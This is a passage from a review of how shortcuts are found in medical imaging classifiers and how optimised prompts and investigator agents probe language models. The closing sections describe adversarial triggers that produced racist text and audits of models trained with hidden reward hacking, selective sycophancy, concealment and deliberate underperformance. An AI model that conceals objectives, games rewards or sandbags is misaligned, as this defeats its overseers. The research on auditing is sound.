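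Kelly and colleagues edit pixels directly. For images that the classifier calls diseased, they first find small sets of pixels that are enough to produce that answer when the rest of the image is covered. To explain why the classifier called a new image healthy, they take the most similar diseased image and collect the brightness values of its important pixels. They then place a rectangle on the healthy image and move the pixels inside it towards those values, one step at a time, until the classifier changes its answer. If that fails, they try a larger rectangle. A doctor can also choose where to place the rectangle, to test whether changing one part of the anatomy is enough to change the answer.

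They report that this works on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, and that the edits stay closer to the original image than those made by generators. The method sacrifices clinical plausibility, which they consider unnecessary for checking a classifier. They argue that if a small change with no medical meaning makes the classifier predict "disease", the engineer ought to know.

That is a fair argument, but an unnatural rectangle again raises the question of whether the classifier normally relies on anything like it. The method also keeps only a sorted list of brightness values, not their arrangement. On the knee X-rays, it could copy the whiteness of a hospital tag but not its letters. If it worked, the engineer would see a pale block in the corner of an X-ray and would have to check her real images to find out what usually appears there.

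## How were shortcuts in medical imaging models actually discovered?

The engineer and her knee classifier are invented, but researchers have found similar shortcuts in real models that read chest X-rays, hip X-rays and photographs of skin. Generated images led to some of these discoveries, but more often researchers found the shortcuts by testing the model at another hospital, regrouping the patients or looking through the images by hand.

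### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital would work at another. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. It measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

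A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Splitting the test set by hospital helped explain why. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones, about the same as networks trained on each hospital separately (0.802 and 0.750). Training on the combined data had not made it better at telling ill patients from healthy ones within a hospital, so the rest of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

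That would work because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score. If $t$ is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and $f$ is the share of X-rays without pneumonia that do, then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

Over the whole collection, $t = 14{,}515/15{,}868 = 0.915$ and $f = 27{,}881/138{,}648 = 0.201$, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for the same rule on the test images. They added this check only after outside reviewers had seen their analysis.

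A network can use the rule only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was wrong on just 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from the two hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was a real cue, but cropping it out would probably have changed little, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When they divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, about 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each region's value also draws on the area around it, so the cues may have been less widespread than this suggests.

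The network also correctly identified which Mount Sinai department had taken each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers then checked the images by hand and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images had inverted colours, so that air looked white, and carried distinctive text. Inverted X-rays are easy to spot, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after the network had separated the departments.

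To confirm that differences in pneumonia rates cause this kind of shortcut, they retrained the detector on five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had the same overall pneumonia rate but divided the cases differently between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
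| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at those two hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1, but the pattern is hard to explain without the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show which features of the image the network used.

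The results also show the risk of relying on a single external score. The network trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, at 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for those trained on one hospital, although it was also the network that could benefit most from recognising the hospital.

### COVID-19 and a marker in the corner

In 2020, several research groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results before running any tests, because the developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues recreated a typical dataset of this kind by combining 408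 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH.

Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays also did badly on the first collection, even though Valencia's COVID-19 images and its other images came from the same region. The researchers tested other explanations, but the problem remained when they used simpler networks and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A shortcut was now the most likely explanation, but they still had to find it.

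Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. The features outside the lungs were only candidate shortcuts, because a heatmap can highlight a bright marker that the model doesn't use, as the hospital-tag experiment showed.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained GANs to turn COVID-negative X-rays into COVID-positive ones, and the reverse. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Since the generators learned from the two sets of images and not from the classifier, their edits show how the datasets differ. DeGrave and colleagues found that the edits reliably changed the classifiers' answers, and concluded that the GANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used. This doesn't follow, because an edit that changes the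 lungs, markers and borders together would also change the answers of a classifier that uses only the markers. Averaging all the images from each source also showed the differences in markers and borders, without a generator.

The most convincing evidence came from cutting and pasting parts of X-rays. Researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the published example, the swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by about 280 in the positive one. Of 1,000 random swaps of patches the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied its predicted odds by about 700.

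The marker could therefore have been found without the generated images. Zech and colleagues had already described the metal tokens, the way the developers collected the data gave strong reason to expect something similar, and the heatmaps highlighted the markers. The shoulders are a better example of a helpful explanation, because the heatmaps drew attention to a less obvious cue, which an edit to a real X-ray then confirmed.

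### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. Suppose that staff at two hospitals use a portable scanner for 80% of patients with pneumonia, who are often too ill to move, and for 20% of patients without it. A classifier that recognises only the scanner would have an AUC of $(1 + 0.8 - 0.2)/2 = 0.80$ at both hospitals, so the external test would show no drop.

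DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both of their collections. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the performance that survived the external test. Their conclusion that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of the disease is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the surviving half depended on these shared cues.

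Chest drains cause a similar problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, and Zech and colleagues note that these tubes appear in many of the NIH images labelled with the condition. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse itself. It might then work well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but fail on a new patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical devices affected predictions more than the disease did.

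Researchers can catch this by scoring treated and untreated patients separately. If 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, a network that finds 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20 has found 84% overall, but only 40% of the patients who still need a diagnosis. To score the groups separately, someone has to think of drains and record which images contain them.

### Hip fractures after matching the patients

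Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used information the hospital had already recorded. Several of them had worked on the pneumonia study, so they suspected from the start that their fracture detector might use that information. For 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, they had five facts about the patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

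All 19 variables could be predicted from the image better than by chance, and the scanner model almost perfectly. The detector had an AUC of 0.78. A model given only the procedural information available when the X-ray was taken, without the image, did better, with an AUC of 0.89.

They then built test sets in which the patients without fractures increasingly resembled the 207 X-rays with fractures:

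| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC of the fracture detector |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient information | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient information and hospital procedures | 0.52 |

By the last row, the detector did no better than guessing. Researchers sometimes match on age and sex as a precaution, but that would not have revealed the problem.

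Matched patients may be harder to diagnose for legitimate reasons, since an older person who has fallen might have other damage that resembles a fracture. But a detector that had learned what fractures look like should still do better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues also ran the test on another team's fracture detector from Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This was an easier test because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, but it shows that matching doesn't make every detector look bad.

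The detector that failed was weak. Its training set contained only 572 X-rays with fractures, and it classified each image from ten summary numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so the detector's output was almost bound to depend on the scanner. The Australian network was trained on more fractures and used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint. The study is good evidence that matching works as a test, but it doesn't show how often better detectors rely on the same shortcut.

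Unlike an external test, matching can detect a shortcut that works everywhere, but only if someone has recorded the relevant variable. If the knee engineer's database doesn't record which X-rays have a tag, she can't match on tags.

### Contrast and sharpness

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, started from reports that COVID-19 networks still took shortcuts when they saw only the lungs. The researchers suspected sharpness and contrast, which can't be cropped out of an X-ray the way a marker can. Both vary with the scanner, its settings and the image-processing software.

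In one study, researchers divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two groups and changed the contrast of one group. Because the X-rays were all normal and the split was random, a network that learned to tell the groups apart had to be using contrast. The researchers trained a second network in the same way to detect changes in sharpness, and called both networks "detectives".

Before using a detective model, the researchers tested it in two ways on COVID-19 data from a Michigan hospital system that had collected its positive and negative images at the same hospitals during the same months. In the first test, the model should fail to separate the two groups. In the second, it should separate them almost perfectly because the researchers had changed the contrast or sharpness of one group. The detective models scored between 0.47 and 0.56 in the first test and perfectly in the second.

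The detectives then scored 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness on COVIDx, a widely available collection of COVID-19 images. On three other collections, their scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.56. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three. A classifier trained on the Michigan images had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 on other collections. Anyone choosing between the two by their internal scores would have picked the COVIDx classifier, even though it performed worse on other collections.

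Zhang and colleagues show that COVIDx contains these shortcuts, but not that the classifier used them. COVIDx may differ in many other ways, and the classifier could have learned those instead. A more direct test would be to equalise the contrast and sharpness of the test images and measure how the classifier's answers change. Their method also requires someone to suspect a shortcut in advance, because they had to think of contrast before they could train a network to detect it.

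Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, trained a classifier on half of a COVID-19 collection pooled from several hospitals and countries and tested it on most of the other half. During training, they penalised it for attending to areas outside the lungs or relying too much on shape, texture or brightness alone. Its F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. The penalty could reduce a network's use of a marker in the corner of an image. But the F1-score can't show whether the network stopped taking shortcuts, because the test images come from the same sources as the training images.

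### Pink skin

The clearest success for generated images is a 2023 audit of five systems that judge whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined two consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and three classifiers from research and competitions, without looking for a particular shortcut.

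For each classifier, they trained generators to turn a photograph into two edited versions, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. They compared the two edits with each other instead of with the original, so that any change the generator made to every picture would cancel out. They also altered an earlier training method to discourage changes that didn't affect the classifier. This should reduce the changes the generator makes to every picture, but it can't guarantee that every remaining change affects the classifier.

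Two dermatologists reviewed thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which edit was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. Most of the differences they noted were medically sensible. For every classifier, they noted darker pigmentation most often, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the edits also changed hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the image looked. DeGrave and colleagues describe several of these cues as previously unreported.

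The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint on real images by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs and recording how each classifier's output changed. Making the photographs pinker shifted the output of DeepDerm, a research classifier, towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the pattern in the edited pairs. Lighting or a camera's colour settings could produce the same tint, so the same patient might get a different result in another room.

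A heatmap would probably not have revealed the tint, because the tint covers the whole picture. Heatmaps also failed to reveal the background blur in the hospital-tag experiment. A developer could have found the tint by routinely testing how the model responds to different colours, but the dermatologists noticed it in the edited pictures without anyone suggesting it, and real photographs confirmed it.

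The evidence for the other cues is weaker because DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add hair or skin grooves to a real photograph without changing anything else. Those findings depend on the generators and the dermatologists' descriptions. Matching could help here too, by comparing the scores of similar benign moles with and without hair. The researchers also found that darker surrounding skin moved the classifiers' outputs towards malignant, but the edits couldn't show whether the cause was skin tone or poor lighting. The repair depends on the cause, since a skin tone problem calls for more photographs of people with dark skin and a lighting problem calls for better control of the camera.

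This audit came closest to testing systems that patients use, because both apps were available to consumers. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's Allen School, adds that a third system in the audit, ModelDerm, was later approved for use in Europe. The researchers had tested an early version, so their results may not apply to the approved one. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) quotes a team member as saying that such audits "would give developers the chance to correct the problem". The audit didn't test a repaired app.

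### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, which edits X-rays according to a researcher's written description, such as adding a lung mass to a healthy person's X-ray. The researcher then checks how a classifier responds. The classifier doesn't influence the edits, unlike in the dermatology audit, where it guided them and people described them afterwards. RoentMod is therefore better suited to testing a suspected shortcut than to finding an unexpected one.

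Cooke and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained to detect many diseases at once use one disease as evidence for another, because sick patients often have several. Two radiology readers first checked 800 edited X-rays and found 93% realistic. The requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of the images for six of the eight diseases, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two.

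They then tested four publicly available models. Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others, even for pairs such as fluid in the lungs and a hernia. In Ark+, the model with the smallest effects, adding a lung mass still moved the typical X-ray up by 20 to 58 percentile points in the ranking for other diseases.

Some of these responses may have been correct. RoentMod often enlarged the heart when it wasn't asked to, in 92% of the edits that added fluid to the lungs and in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other diseases. If an edit that should add only a mass also enlarges the heart, a classifier is right to raise its score for an enlarged heart. This probably doesn't explain all the responses, because Cooke and colleagues report the median change, and in most of the edits for those other diseases the readers did not see an enlarged heart. But the researchers acknowledge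 that the edits may include smaller changes the readers missed.

The generator may also change the overall look of an image. RoentMod reuses much of RoentGen, an earlier model that generates X-rays from text. Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective scored 0.05 when given real X-rays and RoentGen's synthetic ones, which separates the two groups as well as 0.95 would, but with the labels reversed. The problem may be much smaller for RoentMod, because it starts from a real X-ray and Cooke and colleagues found no major differences in brightness after editing. Running RoentMod on the same X-rays without adding a disease would show how much of the response comes from redrawing alone.

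Cooke and colleagues also tried a repair. They trained a new classifier on NIH X-rays together with edited versions, and compared it with a public model trained only on real NIH X-rays. These are the AUCs on real test images from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection that neither model had trained on:

| Disease | NIH, real images only | NIH, with edits | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with edits |
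|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The new classifier did better on all six diseases at the NIH and on five of six in Spain. It also responded much less to unrelated diseases when the researchers repeated the RoentMod test. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that removing the shortcut caused the improvement. If it had, we would expect the largest gains at a new hospital, where old associations between diseases may no longer hold, yet most of the gains were larger at the NIH. The edits also gave the classifier many more examples of rare conditions, which could also explain the improvement. Hernias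 appear in only 0.2% of NIH X-rays, and the hernia score improved greatly in both places. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could add the same number of edited images while keeping the usual combinations of diseases.

The repair also introduced a new fault. Each edited image had only one added disease, and the classifier learned to lower its score for one disease when another was present. That could be dangerous in a hospital, where many patients have more than one disease.

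### The cases compared

Researchers built most of the models in these studies or took them from public collections, so there was usually no clinical system to repair. The dermatology apps are the main exception.

| Case | What raised suspicion | What identified the shortcut | Unknown beforehand? | Evidence from real images | Clinical system changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Lower scores at another hospital | A network that recognises the hospital, heatmaps and manual review | Scanner differences, yes | Retraining with different pneumonia rates | No; research model |
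| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | Separate sources for positive and negative images | Heatmaps, GAN images and averaged images | Markers, no; shoulder position, apparently | Swapped markers and moved shoulders | No; rebuilt research models |
| Chest drains (recounted by Zech and colleagues) | Tubes visible in images of treated patients | Knowledge of how doctors treat the condition | No | Earlier work on medical devices | No specific system involved |
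| Hip fracture (Badgeley and colleagues) | The earlier pneumonia study | Hospital records and matched patients | No | AUC fell to 0.52 after matching | No; research model |
| Contrast and sharpness (Zhang and colleagues) | Shortcuts that remained in lung-only images | Networks trained to detect each feature | No | Present in the data; use by the classifier not tested directly | No; research model |
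| Melanoma (DeGrave and colleagues) | No particular suspicion | Generated pairs described by dermatologists | Yes, for several cues | Tint confirmed on 20,260 photographs; hair and skin texture not | Repair left to developers |
| Several chest diseases (Cooke and colleagues) | Training on many diseases at once | X-rays edited to add one disease | No | Better scores after retraining, with other possible causes | No; public models tested and a new one trained |

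## Do optimised prompts reveal why a language model fails?

The text equivalent of a hospital tag is a word or phrase that happened to accompany one answer in the training data. A prompt search looks for the text that makes a language model most likely to produce a chosen output. If that text includes such a phrase, an engineer can read the shortcut and test it.

### Trigger words that matched the training data

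The best example is *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which describes a search for *triggers*, words that push a model towards the same wrong answer whatever text they are added to. A trigger has to work on many inputs, so it can't depend on a quirk of one sentence and is more likely to reflect something general that the model has learned.

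One of the tasks was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The models were trained on SNLI, a collection of such pairs. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.15%. The model answered "contradiction" for 99.4% of them.

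To check whether the trigger words reflected a pattern in the data, Wallace and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between each word $w$ and each label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}.$$

The score is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing a certain word are, the fraction is 2.7 and the score is about 1.0. "Nobody" had the highest score of any word for contradiction. The paper lists ten triggers for each label. All ten aimed at contradiction ranked in the top 3% of words for that label, and eight of the ten aimed at neutral ranked in the top 2%.

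They then ran the check in reverse. They took words that scored high for contradiction from the dataset, without a search, and added them to entailment pairs. Adding "no" lowered the model's accuracy to 2.3%, and adding "tv" lowered it to 1.5%. The result for "tv" is more convincing because "tv" doesn't contradict the sentence after it, while a person might also read "no" or "nobody" at the start of a sentence as a denial.

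This is good evidence that the models relied on a pattern in the data, but the triggers confirmed a fault that other researchers had already found by analysing the dataset's words. Wallace and colleagues also didn't test whether the pattern caused the failure, which they could have done by retraining a model on data without it.

The search seems to have missed another shortcut. Triggers rarely changed other answers to "entailment", and only five of the ten triggers aimed at that label ranked in its top 5% of words. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase the overlap with every premise, so this kind of search can't exploit a shortcut that depends on how two parts of the input relate.

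The link to the data was weaker for question answering, where a model selects the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Wallace and colleagues added a false answer to each paragraph and searched for surrounding words that would make the model select it. With these triggers, the model selected the false answer for 32% to 48% of questions, depending on their type, compared with 1% to 29% with the false answer alone.

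The trigger for "why" questions contained "because", which has the highest score of any word just before the answers to such questions. But some of the other trigger words never appear near the answers. Wallace and colleagues also built triggers from high-scoring words instead of searching for them, and the best of these did only slightly better than the false answer alone. They conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the triggers found by searching.

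They also cut each question down to its question word. The model then selected the false answer for every "who", "when" and "where" question, and for 96% of "why" questions. They take this as evidence that the model mostly selects an answer of the right type, such as a name for "who". That is probably part of the explanation, but a model given only "who?" has little other information to use. With the full questions, the triggers failed more than half the time, so the rest of the question often mattered.

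For GPT-2, an early text-generating model, the search returned a meaningless sequence that made the model write racist text. Wallace and colleagues counted explicit racism in 63 of 100 samples. When they used only the word in the sequence that names a group of people, they counted it in only 2 of 100. They did not trace the failure to anything in the training data.

### Why the text is often unreadable

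A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. A search that rewards only the target output does not favour sentences over other sequences. *ADAPT* (2026), which develops a search for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a language model, gives the same explanation for the gibberish.

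Researchers can add a reward for fluent text, but this makes the search less effective. *ADAPT* tested whether such a reward would keep the search from getting stuck, and found that stronger versions hindered it across the whole set of features. In *RLPrompt* (2022), prompts with a fluency constraint were more coherent but, according to Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) in *Unnatural language processing*, performed worse. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that look natural, but left finding the best balance between success and readability to future work. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found that leading methods still had difficulty achieving both.

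Like the readability penalty in image searches, a fluency reward can hide what the model responds to most strongly, such as a fragment of computer code.

Even a readable prompt may not show why the model fails. *JevOut* (2026) reports a search for natural sentences that change correct answers to a chosen wrong one, on tasks that include legal reasoning and choosing software tools. Across four systems, a neutral sentence changed 2% to 8% of the answers, while the sentences found by the search changed 61% to 73%.

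Part of that difference may come from the number of attempts. In the system with the lowest rates, a neutral sentence changed 2.2% of answers and the search, with up to 64 calls, changed 61.4%. If each call had an independent 2.2% chance of success, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{64} \approx 0.76,$$

so 76% of answers would change at least once. The chances aren't really independent, because some answers are much more fragile than others. Still, a high total after many attempts shows mainly that the answers are easy to change, and much less about what in each sentence changed them.

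### A failure, a mechanism and a cause

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to mark referral letters as urgent or routine, and a search finds some text that makes it mark routine letters as urgent. The engineer could establish three different things:

- **A failure exists.** Adding the text to 100 routine letters changes the answer for 80 of them.
- **An internal mechanism carries it.** The text activates certain units in the network, and switching those units off prevents most of the changes.
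- **A readable cause in training explains it.** Most urgent letters in the training data came from one clinic and ended with its standard closing line. After retraining on letters without that line, the model no longer reacts to the text.

A developer can demonstrate a failure just by running the model, but she needs access to its internal activations to study the mechanism and to its training data to establish the cause. Understanding the mechanism doesn't tell her the cause, or the reverse. Wallace and colleagues connected "nobody" to the training data without examining the network, and a developer could find the units responsible for a failure without learning why training produced them.

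### Taking unreadable prompts apart

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied which parts of an unreadable prompt have an effect. They collected 208 prompts of ten tokens each. Every prompt made Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, write exactly the same continuation as it had written after an ordinary passage. They then altered the prompts:

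| Change to the prompt | Effect on the continuation |
|---|---|
| Delete tokens | 73% of prompts could lose some tokens with no effect, 2.6 of the ten on average |
| Replace a remaining token with another common one | 76% of tokens had at least one substitute with no effect |
| Shuffle all the tokens | Almost none of the original wording survived (similarity 0.03, where 1 is identical) |
| Shuffle all but the last token | Similarity of 0.06 |

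The last token mattered most. Deleting or replacing it almost always changed the continuation, and it often led naturally into the continuation's first word. Some earlier tokens were filler that many unrelated tokens could replace. Others worked as loose keywords that only a few tokens of similar meaning could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

People can partly recognise this structure. The four researchers marked the tokens that looked important, and those tokens had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. However, the researchers were experts and could see the continuation while marking. An engineer who knows what output to expect is in a similar position, but recognising which tokens matter doesn't tell her why they matter.

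Ordinary passages gave similar results. The researchers could delete 61% of their tokens, on average, without changing the continuation, so machine-made prompts are not unusual in containing many words that have little effect on the output. Deleting tokens is therefore a sensible first step with any unreadable prompt, since it may leave a shorter text with fewer distractions. But the prompts in these experiments produced harmless sentences, not failures, and the researchers changed only the prompts, not the network, so the results don't locate a mechanism.

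Kervadec and colleagues looked inside two language models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. The larger model got 28.8% right with hand-written prompts, 46.1% with machine-made text, and 58.0% with prompts made of numerical vectors that match no text.

The researchers then measured how much different prompts activated the same internal units, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Units typical of hand-written prompts tended to respond to normal words, while those typical of machine-made prompts responded more to code, symbols and word fragments.

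This evidence is observational. Kervadec and colleagues selected units to which the output was sensitive, so the units probably had some influence, but they didn't switch the units off to see whether the answer changed. They acknowledge that they can't explain why unnatural prompts work. They also ran the search on untrained copies of the larger model, and the resulting text prompts almost never produced the right answer. So the response to such prompts depends on training, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the training data matters.

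An optimised prompt may therefore produce the same output as ordinary text through different internal processing. If gibberish makes the referral model mark a letter as urgent, the units involved may play little part when it processes real letters. The same doubt applies to feature visualisations, whose activations in the early layers of an image network did not resemble those for photographs. Of the two language models, both tiny by current standards, the larger tended to show more overlap between kinds of prompt, so the difference might shrink as models grow.

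*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes starting from the model's mechanism. The method first identifies the *circuit* for a task, meaning the group of components that performs it, and then uses adversarial inputs to find which of those components are vulnerable. This ties a failure to particular parts of the model, but it requires working out the circuit first, which is easier for a small, well-defined task than for sorting medical letters.

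### Do the same prompts work on other models?

If a prompt causes the same failure in several models, they may have learned that failure from similar data. A failure that the prompt causes in only one model may be a quirk of that model.

The results of Wallace and colleagues fit this idea. Their inference triggers, which were strongly linked to the training data, worked about as well on a model not used in the search. That model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell by 90 percentage points, compared with 89 for the two models used in the search. The question-answering triggers, which were less strongly linked to the training data, transferred unevenly. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded 48% of the time on the original model and between 4% and 22% of the time on three others. Removing some tokens from the "why" trigger raised its success rate on one of those three models from 50% to 73%,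 so part of the trigger was specific to the original model.

Other early studies also found partial transfer. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) tested 100 prompts that made GPT-2 write particular toxic phrases on the larger GPT-3. GPT-3 wrote the identical phrase for 4% of them and something toxic for 21%. In *RLPrompt*, prompts optimised on small models worked as well or better on larger ones, but prompts optimised on large models did much worse on smaller ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) reports that unreadable prompts which imitate readable ones also transfer between models.

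In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) found that prompts performed worse when moved to another model. When they used more than one model in the search, the resulting prompts transferred better, contained more English words and depended less on word order. Searching across several models may therefore filter out some of the gibberish, but it may also miss a fault that only the deployed model has. For example, if one hospital's closing line misled only the referral model, a search that favours prompts that also work on other models would be less likely to return it.

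Transfer between models also can't reveal the cause. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that unnatural prompts may work across models because the models share an architecture and much of their web training text. An engineer who sees a prompt succeed on five models still has to look for the pattern in the data.

### Finding a fault without knowing the output

All these searches need someone to choose a target output, such as "contradiction", a false answer or a toxic phrase. An engineer who doesn't suspect a problem with the referral model doesn't know which output to choose.

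One well-known failure was found without optimised prompts. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they were grouping the vocabulary tokens of GPT-2 and a related model by their internal representations when they noticed strange ones near the centre. Many of these tokens made GPT-3 behave erratically. The pair were also developing a prompt search at the time, but the clustering drew their attention to the tokens. A clue to the cause also came without optimisation, when readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation* recognised a number of the tokens as the usernames of people who count together on Reddit. A plausible explanation is that these names were frequent enough to get their own tokens but rare in the text that the models learned from.

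An investigator model is a language model that searches for prompts to give another model and writes them in natural language. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains the investigator by rewarding it when the other model produces a specified behaviour. A person can specify the behaviour as an exact piece of text or as a written description. The prompts are readable but can still be uninformative. For example, a prompt that tells the model to repeat the target text would succeed without revealing a fault.

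In an *auditing game*, people look for a planted fault without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The model had learned *reward hacking*, or getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and they had trained it to conceal this. In another 2025 game, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were doing this.

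People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from invented documents that describe it, and half from sample conversations that demonstrate it. All of them were also trained, either weakly or strongly, not to disclose it.

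This extra training made direct questions less useful. Even without it, a model's account of itself can be convincing but unfaithful, as Agarwal and colleagues warned.

The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to the model | Successful runs |
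|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Conversation | 30.9% |
| The model continues raw text | Control over the prompt format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | Control over the prompt format | 53.2% |
| The agent fixes the start of the model's reply | Control over the prompt format | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

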